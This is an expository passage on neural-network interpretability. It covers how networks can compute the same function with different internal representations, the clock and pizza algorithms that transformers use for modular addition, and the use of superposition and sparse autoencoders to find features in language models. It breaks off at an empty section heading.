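Non-linear networks can also compute the same function with different representations, although nobody has a complete list of their solutions. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. They then altered it so that its activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, while its predicted label for every training image stayed the same. Keeping the labels is easier than keeping the whole input-output function, but they could also produce a task-agnostic representation using changes that preserve the function exactly, such as rescaling units or adding units that have no effect on the output. Both of these changes made the network more sensitive to noise in its weights.

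The elephant representations are possible, but ordinary training is unlikely to produce them. Braun and colleagues trained their digit network from small initial weights, and its representation was task-specific until they altered it. Experiments are needed to determine whether training itself can produce representations that give a misleading picture of a network's computations.

### Features with unequal shares of the variance

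Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report several independent features of the same input. In the basic experiment, the input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd:

easy = A

hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

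The network learned both features perfectly, even on inputs outside its training set. It computed a separate output for each feature from the same last hidden layer, so the two features had equivalent roles from that layer onwards.

The researchers measured a feature's share of the variance by predicting every unit's activation from the feature's value. A follow-up paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports a share of over 50% for the easy feature and around 5% for the hard one. A plot of the two directions with the most variance showed a clear cluster for each of the easy feature's two values and almost no trace of the hard feature.

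The hard feature was important despite its small share. Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the activations predicted with a feature present and with it absent, and pushed the network's state in that direction. This reversed the network's answers about that feature without affecting its answers about the other, unless the push was extremely large. Reversing the answers about the hard feature took a much smaller push. The hard feature resembles the second unit of the rescaled network, which has small activations and a large outgoing weight.

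Part of the imbalance came from the order of learning. Networks normally learn the easy feature first, and training them on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Hard features can also have several different encodings. For example, a network can find out whether exactly one of X and Y is true in two ways:

(X or Y) and not (X and Y)

(X and not Y) or (Y and not X)

The intermediate results differ, so a measurement of the final answer alone misses some of the activity involved in computing it. The gap vanished when the researchers both counted every pattern of the relevant inputs and trained the hard feature first.

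Factors largely unrelated to difficulty also affected a feature's share. Features present in 10% of the training examples had smaller shares than equally difficult ones present in 50%. In transformers that output features in sequence, earlier features generally had larger shares at the output end.

The bias does not always favour the easy feature. In image networks trained to output colour, texture and shape, colour was the easiest to learn in both designs tested. Colour took the largest share of the variance in the ordinary design, but the bias favoured shape in a ResNet, whose connections can skip layers. One combination of training methods also slightly favoured the hard feature in the basic experiment. A feature's share of the variance therefore depends on many details of training and design, and researchers cannot apply a standard correction for difficulty.

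### What an analysis of representations can miss

Lampinen and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that many methods treat variance as a measure of importance, and so tend to find only some of the features a network uses. They compared networks using tables of how similarly each network represents different inputs. By this measure, networks that computed both the easy and the hard feature looked very similar to those that computed only the easy one, and very different from those that computed only the hard one. Networks trained on several hard features could look more like networks trained on easier features than like one another.

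This could affect how researchers judge models of the brain. They often treat the similarity between two people's brain activity as the limit on how closely a model can be expected to match it, and attribute the remaining differences to noise. But if two people encode the same hard feature in incompatible ways, some of those differences are part of the computation.

Ablations and other interventions only partly solve the problem. Researchers usually choose what to intervene on with the same methods, so they can confirm that a feature matters without ever testing the features those methods missed. A strong intervention on one feature may also overwhelm the effects of others, making that feature look like the only cause. Ignoring variance would not help either, because a network's activations contain a lot of variation that has no effect on its behaviour.

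Homomorphic encryption is the extreme case. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and each step produces an encrypted version of the result the ordinary calculation would give. The computation can be perfectly systematic even though the representations are designed to be unreadable. Such encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues take this as a hint that practical constraints push brains and trained networks towards simpler representations.

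They conclude that the easy feature does affect behaviour, so an analysis that finds only this feature is correct but incomplete. They recommend first describing everything the system does, then looking for representations that explain all of it. In their small networks, this would quickly show that the easy feature doesn't explain all of the behaviour. It is much harder to do for a brain or a large model, because nobody has described its full range of behaviour.

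### Two networks that draw the same skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) ask whether some representations of a function are better than others. They compare pairs of small networks that draw the same image. Each network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so the image shows the network's complete input-output function. Each hidden unit's activation across all positions also forms an image, which makes the network's internals unusually easy to inspect.

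One network of each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. Users picked favourites from 15 images, and an evolutionary algorithm made altered copies of the networks that drew them. Other users could continue from any published image. Kumar and colleagues took a network that draws a skull and rewrote it in a standard layered form without changing its computation. They then gave a second network the same layout and random starting weights. They trained it for 100,000 steps by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights to reduce error, and it now draws an effectively identical skull.

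In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers and persists, and separate units represent the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained copy, the symmetry appears only in the output. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network may open the mouth or make an eye wink, whereas changing any weight in the copy distorts the skull in a meaningless way. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes the same contrast for a butterfly, whose trained copy has asymmetrical activations with fine patterns unrelated to the wings.

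Kumar and colleagues call the copy's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because it encodes one regularity, such as symmetry, in several separate pieces, and entangled because changing one aspect of the image affects others that should be independent. They call the opposite a unified factored representation. They hypothesise that conventional training tends to produce fractured and entangled representations, perhaps including in large language models, and that this harms generalisation, creativity and further learning.

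The derivation with G suggests that the copy may be just as orderly along directions other than its individual units. To check this, Kumar and colleagues looked along the directions with the most variance in each layer, and also changed all the weights together in random directions. The copy still looked disorderly, while the Picbreeder skull still varied in meaningful ways, so a simple rotation probably doesn't explain the difference. However, the rescaled network showed that two networks with the same function can differ greatly in how much they respond to a given change in their weights, so the size of a distortion is weaker evidence than its lack of symmetry.

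Kumar and colleagues also answer some narrower doubts. Picbreeder networks mix unusual activation functions such as sine waves, but the disorder also appeared in trained networks that used only ReLU. The paper shows only a selection of the weight changes, but they also released the full set.

The cause of the difference is less clear. The two networks differ in their learning algorithm, their history and the information they received. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared long before anything like a skull, and later images built on it. Users also kept choosing networks whose variations appealed to them, while the copy had to match one fixed image that contained no evidence that mouths open. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same kind of evolution, aimed at a fixed image without human guidance, produced more bloated networks. This suggests that pursuing a fixed target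 matters more than the choice of algorithm. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find solutions built from reusable parts, but only within a narrow range of depth and connectivity.

Going from one skull to a language model is also a large extrapolation. Kumar and colleagues note that GPT-3 (2020) could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, while GPT-4 got both right. They accept that more data may have unified the model's arithmetic, or may only have covered more cases while leaving it fractured. We can't tell which from correct answers alone. In the terms of *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025), two representations can be equivalent on observed data and still differ under intervention.

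Further training is one way to reveal such a difference. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, retrained networks on only part of their input, first towards a changed pattern and then back to the original. After many repetitions, they tested the part that the retraining had left out. One of their functions was y = |x|, which a hand-built network can compute as

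y = k[ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)], with k = 1.

Changing the slope k on the right also changes it on the left, and changing it back restores both sides. The hand-built and Picbreeder networks forgot much less than networks trained from scratch, but only when the new pattern suited their existing organisation. Even a suitable change could break that organisation if it was too large.

The test is better at detecting entanglement than fracture. A network with separate slopes for the two sides,

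y = k₁ReLU(x) + k₂ReLU(−x),

encodes the symmetry twice, but retraining k₁ on the right would leave the left untouched. It would pass the test without having a unified representation. Lehman and Stanley also concede that several unified representations may fit the same data equally well. Between −1 and 1, for instance, |x| is also part of a repeating triangular wave, for which frequency would be as natural a thing to vary as slope.

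### Grouping units by their effects

If activity is an unreliable guide to importance, researchers can instead group units by what they do to the output. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, combine a unit's receptive field, which is what it responds to, with its projective field, which is how it affects later stages. In the simplest version, the contribution of unit j to an output y is its activation times the output's sensitivity to that activation:

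cⱼ = hⱼ × ∂y/∂hⱼ

If the chosen output of the rescaled network is the sum y₁ + y₂, the first unit contributes 10x₁ × 0.1 = x₁ and the second contributes 0.1x₂ × 10 = x₂. These contributions are the same as before the rescaling, so the misleading 99.99% disappears. But if G mixes the units into x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, the first unit contributes the entire sum and the second contributes nothing, even though y₁ and y₂ each depend on both units. Measuring contributions therefore corrects for the scale of the units, but the result still depends on how the network mixes quantities among them and on which output the researcher chooses.

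Melander and colleagues applied the method to ResNet-50, an image network that distinguishes 1,000 classes. Its units form channels, each of which looks for the same pattern at every position in the image. The analysis has four steps:

1. Choose a single output to explain, in this case the score of the network's top-ranked class.
2. Calculate each unit's contribution to it, averaging the sensitivity over ten steps to reduce errors from local fluctuations, and add up the contributions within each channel.
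3. Repeat this for 50,000 images, and train a second network to rebuild the results from a few "modes" at a time. A mode is a group of channels that tend to contribute together.
4. Trace each mode back to the parts of the image that drive its effect.

Contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were, and became more concentrated in later layers. Contributions can also show that an active ReLU unit lowers the score of a class. The unit's activation can't show this, because it is never negative. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions tended to also have large negative ones at other positions in the image. This relationship weakened in later layers.

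Modes built from activations reconstructed their own data about as accurately as modes built from contributions, but the contribution modes matched the image classes better, especially in intermediate layers. They were also more useful for ablation. Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two modes most closely associated with black widow spiders, greatly reduced recognition of these spiders and had little effect on other classes. Keeping only selected channels produced a network that could accurately recognise only the chosen class.

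As with the microprocessor, such selective damage does not show that the channels belong to one class. The modes suggest that they do not, because two modes associated with violins responded to features, such as shiny wood and hands, that also helped the network to recognise other classes.

The method still requires several choices. The analyses of modes used only positive contributions, so they leave out how channels suppress classes. Contribution modes again guided ablations better than activation modes in a vision transformer, an image network built from attention blocks, but the ablations were less effective than in ResNet-50. Melander and colleagues suspect that summing contributions across positions, which suits ResNet-50, may suit transformers less well.

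Melander and colleagues also studied the retina, using existing three-layer networks that predict how its output cells, called ganglion cells, respond to natural scenes. Earlier work had found that hidden units in such models closely match recordings from interneurons, the cells between the retina's light receptors and its output cells, even though researchers had not fitted the models to those recordings. Melander and colleagues chose the unusualness of the ganglion cells' combined response as the output to explain. Different modes drove the cells at different moments, and a cell's preferred pattern changed with the combination of active modes. The pattern was sometimes the familiar spot with a contrasting surround and sometimes an oriented or textured pattern.

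The modes explain these changes by groups of interneurons that act together, and they predict which visual patterns should activate each group. An account that gives each ganglion cell one fixed receptive field would miss the changes. The evidence so far comes from models, so experimenters would have to record from or disturb real interneurons to test the predictions.

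## A small transformer that adds numbers on a circle

Networks can compute the same function with different representations, and they can also process the same representation in different ways. The best-studied example is modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero when they reach a limit called the modulus. Hours on a clock work this way, with 12 in place of zero. Nine hours after 5 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because 5 + 9 = 14 and 14 − 12 = 2. In general, for a modulus p, (a + b) mod p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p.

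### Circles, angles and waves

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a transformer that had learned addition modulo 113. It had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 ordinary units. It received two numbers, a and b, and an equals sign, and scored each of the 113 possible answers. Nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes between 4 and 6, so the numbers were arbitrary symbols at first.

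The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised these but did badly on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when it quickly became accurate on them too. This delayed improvement is known as grokking. Nanda and colleagues wanted to know what the network had learned by then, and concluded that it adds numbers in three steps:

1. It places each number on several circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network stores the cosine and sine of this angle.
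2. It combines the cosines and sines of the two inputs to get those of the summed angle:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. It compares the summed angle with the angle of each possible answer c. Each circle adds a multiple of cos(w(a + b − c)) to the score of c, and this is largest when c is the correct answer.

One circle would be enough in principle, but the correct answer would barely outscore its neighbours. With k = 1, it scores 1 and they score 0.998. The network mainly used five frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5, while an answer that is one too high scores about −2, because four of the five waves are negative there.

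### Testing the explanation

Several measurements support this account. The vectors for the input numbers contained only six substantial frequencies, and later stages made little use of one of them. The weights from the units to the scores used almost exclusively ten directions in activation space, a cosine and a sine for each of the other five frequencies. For 433 of the 512 units, a formula with a single frequency could predict the activations well.

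Nanda and colleagues then replaced or removed parts of the computation and measured the loss, the error that training tries to reduce. Giving all 113 answers equal probability would produce a loss of about 4.7.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 units' activations with the fitted formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the parts of the activations that encode the summed angles | 0.00000006 |
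| Remove all but the five main frequencies from the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions | 0.00000012 |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also increased the loss substantially, whereas removing any other frequency did no harm. This is much better evidence than the microprocessor lesions provided, because the researchers had a specific account of the computation that correctly predicted which parts the network needed. Some of the ablations improved performance, presumably by removing activity that only interfered with the answer.

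The same account helped to explain grokking. The circles developed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while performance on new pairs barely changed. Performance then improved suddenly as the training penalty on large weights removed what remained of the memorised solution.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained similar transformers on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and another had constant attention weights, so its attention block could only add the two numbers' vectors. Both networks placed the numbers on circles, but they appeared to add them in different ways.

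Zhong and colleagues call the method that Nanda's group had described the clock algorithm. It has to multiply the cosines and sines of one number by those of the other. Attention makes this possible because an attention head multiplies information from each position by a weight that itself depends on the input. With constant attention, the network used what Zhong and colleagues call the pizza algorithm, which starts from the average of the two points:

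½(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The last bracket is a point on the circle at half the summed angle. The factor in front of it depends only on how far apart the two numbers are. It shortens the average as the numbers move apart, with the length reaching zero when they are on opposite sides of the circle.

On a 12-hour dial each hour is 30°, so 5 is at 150° and 9 is at 270°. Their coordinates are (−0.87, 0.5) and (0, −1), which average to (−0.43, −0.25). This point is 0.5 from the center, at an angle of 210°. Doubling the angle gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 o'clock.

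| | 5 + 9 | 5 + 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Angles | 150° and 270° | 150° and 330° |
| Clock: summed angle | 420°, so the answer is 2 | 480°, so the answer is 4 |
| Pizza: average point | Length 0.5, direction 210° | Length 0, no direction |
| Pizza: doubled direction | 420°, so the answer is 2 | None |

The direction has to be doubled because pairs with the same answer can have averages on opposite sides of the centre. For example, 12 + 2 also gives 2 o'clock, but its average points to 30° rather than 210°. Doubling either direction gives 60°. Each answer therefore corresponds to two opposite slices of the disc, which is why the method is called the pizza.

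A network can approximate the doubling without multiplying anything. If the average has direction t, then

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t,

and a similar combination of absolute values approximates sin 2t. Two ReLU units are enough to compute each absolute value. For 5 + 9, these approximations give about 63° instead of 60°, and the nearest hour is still 2. Zhong and colleagues found that real networks use more complicated versions of this circuit.

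In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe how a computation can be spread across many units. They trained a network with 512 ReLU units that, like the pizza network, adds the vectors of its two inputs. Each unit learned a single frequency, and its output weights had twice the phase of its input weights, so a unit that responds most to numbers at a certain angle adds most to the score of the answer at double that angle. A single unit gives a noisy result, but the phases of the units for each frequency were spread evenly around the circle, so their errors largely cancelled out.

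### Evidence for two algorithms

The algorithms predict different scores for an answer c:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Zhong and colleagues reduced the constant-attention network's input vectors to one circle at a time and compared the network's scores with both formulas. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the clock formula about 75%, so a formula can fit a network's output fairly well even when it describes the wrong algorithm.

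The networks also responded differently to small changes in their inputs. If a network uses only the sum of two vectors, a small change to one has the same effect as the same change to the other. Zhong and colleagues measured the similarity of these effects on a scale from −1 to 1. The similarity was 0.99 with constant attention and 0.33 with ordinary attention.

They then trained many networks whose attention patterns mixed ordinary and constant attention. As the share of ordinary attention increased, the learned method switched fairly sharply from the pizza to the clock. Wider networks needed a larger share to learn the clock. Some networks near the boundary may have used the clock on some circles and the pizza on others.

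### Why the pizza needs several circles

With a single circle, the constant-attention network was right only 32.8% of the time, because it failed on pairs that were nearly opposite each other. With three circles, its accuracy rose to 91.4%, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another. The three circles had frequencies of 17, 3 and 44. For two numbers that differ by 26, the average of their positions has length 0.03 on the first circle, 0.53 on the second and 0.34 on the third.

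The length is also never exactly zero when the modulus p is an odd prime such as 59. Two numbers are exactly opposite only if k(a − b) equals p/2 plus a multiple of p, which is impossible because k(a − b) is a whole number and p/2 is not.

On the 12-hour dial, adding more circles would not help the pizza formula compute 5 + 11. On circles where k is odd, 5 and 11 are still opposite each other, so their average is zero. On circles where k is even, 5 and 11 fall on the same point, but so do 4 and 10. The formula would therefore give the right answer, 4, the same score as the wrong answer, 10.

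### The same circles, different operations

The clock and the pizza are different operations on the same representational motif, the circle. A representational decomposition of the input vectors would be correct for both networks but would not show how either one adds, and a researcher who stopped there might assume that they add in the same way. To tell the algorithms apart, the researcher has to follow what happens to the two points, for example by testing pairs on opposite sides of a circle.

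Networks trained on modular addition do not always arrange the numbers in circles. Only 34% of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer transformers had circular input vectors by a strict criterion, and the share was between 6% and 12% among those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of these networks' algorithms for later study. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that showing circles can represent modular addition does not explain why networks learn them.

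### Attempts to unify the algorithms

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are versions of a single, more general procedure based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us find a number from its remainders. For instance, 5 + 9 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by either 3 or 4. The hours that leave a remainder of 2 are 2, 5, 8 and 11 when divided by 3, and 2, 6 and 10 when divided by 4. Only 2 is in both lists, so 5 + 9 is 2 on the clock.

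This works on a dial because 12 = 3 × 4, but a prime modulus has no such factors. McCracken and colleagues therefore replace the exact lists with approximate lists of numbers that are close together on a particular circle. Each circle puts different numbers next to each other, so each favours a different set of answers, but the correct answer is in every set. They show that the number of circles needed to separate the correct answer clearly from the rest grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. In experiments, the number of frequencies grew at roughly this rate in clock networks, pizza networks and networks without attention. When the modulus was 66, which does have factors, the networks tended to use frequencies that matched the exact lists.

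This proposal is compatible with the distinction between clock and pizza. McCracken and colleagues compare their procedure to a search algorithm that programmers can implement with different data structures, and they accept that quite different circuits could carry it out. The networks are alike at that level of description. Unlike the general procedure, though, the clock and pizza formulas indicate which pairs of numbers will be hard for a network to add.

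Many of the same researchers later made a stronger claim. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) argues that networks with ordinary and constant attention use the same algorithm, and that the clock does not arise naturally in practice. The researchers took a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released and grouped its units by frequency. In the group they show, two directions explained over 99% of the variance in the units' inputs, and the states filled a disc, as the pizza algorithm predicts. They also trained hundreds of networks and found that, with either kind of attention, units usually responded most strongly when the two numbers were equal.

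Some of their other results suggest that a difference remains. In networks with ordinary attention, a few units also responded to the summed angle, which requires some multiplication before the signal reaches those units. The two kinds of network still differed strongly on Zhong and colleagues' measure of how symmetrically a network treats its two inputs, though the measure could not classify every network correctly.

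The remaining 1% of the variance could still contain a product that affects the answer, because Lampinen and colleagues showed that a network can depend heavily on a feature with a small share of the variance. Zhong and colleagues had found that their clock network's accuracy did not depend on the distance between the numbers, even when they left it with one circle. A network that used only the average would have failed on pairs of numbers nearly opposite each other on the circle. At least some networks therefore probably do more than the pizza algorithm, even if most of their activity resembles it.

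Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also describe all these networks as approximating the same map, from a pair of angles to their sum. Any network that represents its inputs and answers as angles and adds them correctly must approximate this map somehow. The description is therefore accurate, but it doesn't settle whether networks that take different intermediate steps use different algorithms.

The case for a common algorithm is clearer in modular multiplication. When researchers used the waves that suit addition to analyse networks trained on multiplication, the networks seemed to use nearly every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the order of the numbers. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. If we put the numbers round a circle in that order and count positions from zero, we can multiply two numbers by adding their positions. The numbers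 6 and 4 are at positions 3 and 4, which add up to 7, or position 1 after a full turn of six. The number there is 3, which is also the remainder when 6 × 4 = 24 is divided by 7. With the numbers in the corresponding order for modulo 113, a transformer's representation used few frequencies and its units formed clear groups, so the apparent disorder came from the choice of variables, as it did in the two-unit network.

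### Helices in language models

Language models also seem to use circles to add, though they learn arithmetic from text rather than from a table of sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B add two numbers from 0 to 99. This is ordinary addition, so a model also needs to represent overall size. The paper describes each number by its position on a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, or spiral. The circle with period 10 corresponds to the last digit, and the one with period 2 separates odd from even numbers.

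To test whether the models use this helix, the paper gives GPT-J a problem such as a′ + b and replaces its internal state for a′ with the helix for a different number, a. It then measures how much this increases the score of the answer a + b.

| Replacement for the state | Largest average increase in score |
|---|---|
| The model's complete state for a | 8.34 |
| The helix, using nine numbers | 7.21 |
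| The circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The nine directions with the most variance | 6.13 |
| A polynomial in a | 3.09 |

Removing the helix from the state did about as much damage as removing the entire state, which is strong evidence that GPT-J depends on the helix for addition. The helix explained other tasks less well. For integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, the directions with the most variance worked better, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too.

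Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that all three models use the clock algorithm. In GPT-J, attention heads bring the helices for a and b to the last position in the text, blocks of ordinary units build a helix for a + b, and later blocks use it to produce the answer. Nikankin and colleagues had argued in 2024 that language models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics in specific units instead of a single algorithm.

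Even if the models build a helix for a + b, that would not show whether they use the clock or the pizza algorithm, because both produce a point at the summed angle. The pizza algorithm does this by doubling the angle of the average, and its point is closer to the centre when the inputs are far apart on the circle. A better test would be whether the circles for a + b shrink when a and b are on opposite sides, as 12 and 17 are on the circle with period 10.

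## A language model divided by what its activations represent

Kantamneni and Tegmark could look for helices because they knew the language models were adding numbers and suspected circles were involved. Researchers have no such clues for most of what a language model does. Text can be about almost anything, and nobody has a list of the features a model encodes. To divide its activations by the information they carry, researchers need a method that finds the features and their vehicles at the same time.

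### Why single units are poor parts

Listing a language model's units is not an adequate way to divide it by what its activations represent, because so many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a unit in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages that browsers send to websites) and Korean text.

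In some parts of a model, there is no reason to expect individual units to be meaningful. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that an invertible matrix G and its inverse G⁻¹ can be inserted into a transformer's residual stream, as in a linear network, without changing the output, so the stream's individual coordinates have no special status. Inside a multi-layer perceptron, an activation function such as ReLU acts on each unit separately. This encourages features to line up with units during training, but often they still don't.

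One cause of polysemantic units, which respond to more than one feature, is that they can reduce the training error. Bricken and colleagues imagine that every text has one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and that each calls for a different next word. The network has one unit, which is either on or off. If the unit is on only for A, the network predicts the right word for A and gives equal probability to three words otherwise, so the average loss is ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the unit is on for both A and B, the network always gives equal probability to two words, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic unit. They also trained models in which only one unit could be active at a time, and many units were still hard to interpret.

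### Five features in two dimensions

The other main cause is superposition, in which a network encodes more features than it has units. Elhage and colleagues studied it in very small networks that squeeze a list of features x into a shorter vector h and then try to rebuild the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that encodes one feature. Multiplying h by Wᵀ measures how much of each direction is in h, and b contains a constant for each feature.

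Suppose there are five features and h has only two dimensions. The network can point the five directions at the corners of a regular pentagon. If each direction has length 1, a feature with the value 1 adds cos 72° = 0.309 to the measurements of its two neighbours and cos 144° = −0.809 to those of the other two. Setting b = −0.309 cancels the overlap with the neighbours, and the ReLU sets negative values to zero. The table numbers the features in order around the pentagon and gives each active feature the value 1.

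| Active features | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is active, the network recovers it without adding any false ones, but its value comes out a little low. Lengthening every direction to about 1.2 and changing b to −0.447 can correct this. With or without that change, the network outputs zero for a feature whose value is below 0.309.

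When features 1 and 3 are active together, the model outputs zero for both and a positive value for feature 2, which is absent. Features 1 and 3 each get 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 = −0.118, which the ReLU turns into zero. Feature 2 receives 0.309 from each of them, and the bias cancels only one of these contributions, leaving 0.309. Reading h differently would not help, because the directions for 1 and 3 add up to exactly 0.618 times the direction for 2, so h is the same as if feature 2 were active alone with the value 0.618. The same problem affects five of the ten possible pairs.

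The value of this arrangement depends on how often features occur together. If each of the five features is active in half of all inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active 81% of the time. If each is active in 5% of inputs, this happens only 2.3% of the time, and the network can represent three extra features with only occasional mistakes. Elhage and colleagues found that a trained network stored more features when each was active less often. When five features of differing importance were always active, the network encoded the two most important ones along perpendicular directions and ignored the rest. When each was zero 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was zero 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

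The ReLU is essential. Without it, and with equally important features, the loss is roughly

Σᵢ (1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²,

where Wᵢ is the direction for feature i. The first sum is the cost of features that the network fails to encode, and the second is the cost of interference. Two perpendicular directions leave three features out and cost 3. The pentagon leaves none out, but its interference costs 7.5, and shortening the directions can only bring the total down to 3. So a linear network never gains from superposition. With a ReLU, negative overlaps cost nothing as long as only one feature is active, and a negative bias removes small positive overlaps too.

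The number of directions that can be nearly perpendicular to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in a space. Elhage and colleagues therefore suggest that a real network may imitate a much larger one that has a separate unit for every feature. They also found that toy networks could calculate simple functions of features in superposition, such as their absolute values. But they say it is very unclear which of these results apply to real networks, and they suspect that the neat geometry is partly peculiar to the toy model. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), a later study of the same model, distinguishes partial representation, in which directions overlap and the network still drops some features, from full representation, in which it keeps them all.

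Real features are also rarely independent. The toy networks tended to use perpendicular directions for features that occurred together and opposite directions for features that never did. With too few dimensions to do this, they could merge two features that always occurred together into a single direction that represented their sum. A researcher would be right to treat that direction as one part of the network, even though the data contained two features.

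### How a sparse autoencoder works

If only a few features are active at a time, researchers can try to undo superposition. They look for a large set of directions, called a dictionary, such that each activation vector is close to a sum of just a few of them. Both Bricken's group and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used a sparse autoencoder to do this. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train on a language model's activation vectors x, while the model itself stays unchanged:

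1. **Encoder.** It computes an activation for each latent: fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ).
2. **Decoder.** It rebuilds the vector from the latents' directions dᵢ: x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ.
3. **Loss.** Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce |x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ|dᵢ|.

The first term of the loss measures reconstruction error. The second penalises the use of latents, and a larger λ makes fewer of them active. Multiplying fᵢ by the length of dᵢ prevents the autoencoder from lowering the penalty just by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions.

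The two terms conflict. If x = a·dᵢ, where dᵢ is a direction of length 1, the loss is lowest when fᵢ = a − λ/2, so the autoencoder underestimates every latent and sets any weaker than λ/2 to zero. Some later designs avoid this problem by replacing the penalty with a limit on the number of active latents. TopK, for example, keeps only the k most active latents for each vector.

In the pentagon example, when h is 0.618 times the direction for feature 2, the autoencoder could use features 1 and 3 at a penalty of 2λ or feature 2 alone at a penalty of 0.618λ. The preference for few latents makes it use feature 2. This is usually correct if features are rare, but wrong whenever features 1 and 3 are the ones present.

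Bricken and colleagues chose an autoencoder over more powerful methods of dictionary learning because they feared that those methods might extract features the language model itself could not use. An autoencoder has roughly the same structure as a layer of the model, so it should have similar abilities. The researchers also left the model's output out of the loss, which let them use a latent's effect on the output as a separate test.

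### From one layer to production models

Bricken's group at the AI company Anthropic studied a model with a single layer of 512 ordinary units. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors, and mostly examined one with 4,096 latents. Some latents, such as those for Arabic script, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of writing computer data as letters and digits), had a much clearer meaning than any unit. Activating the base64 latent made the model write base64.

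It was unclear whether the method would work on a large model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was selling at the time. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. One latent in the largest dictionary responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and more weakly to similar bridges and other monuments. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the dictionary only on text. Many other latents each responded to the same concept in several languages.

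On average, fewer than 300 latents were active at each token, and their reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance of the activations. The remaining variance, up to 35%, could still matter, because in Lampinen's networks a feature with a small share of the variance could be just as necessary as one with a large share. Many latents were also useless. In the largest dictionary, about 65% were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 2% in the smallest.

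In the same year, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced the activations at one layer with the dictionary's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power. The dictionary therefore lost some information that GPT-4 uses to predict text, but not necessarily nine-tenths of it, because the last 90% of training improves predictions much less than the first 10%.

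### Splitting and absorption

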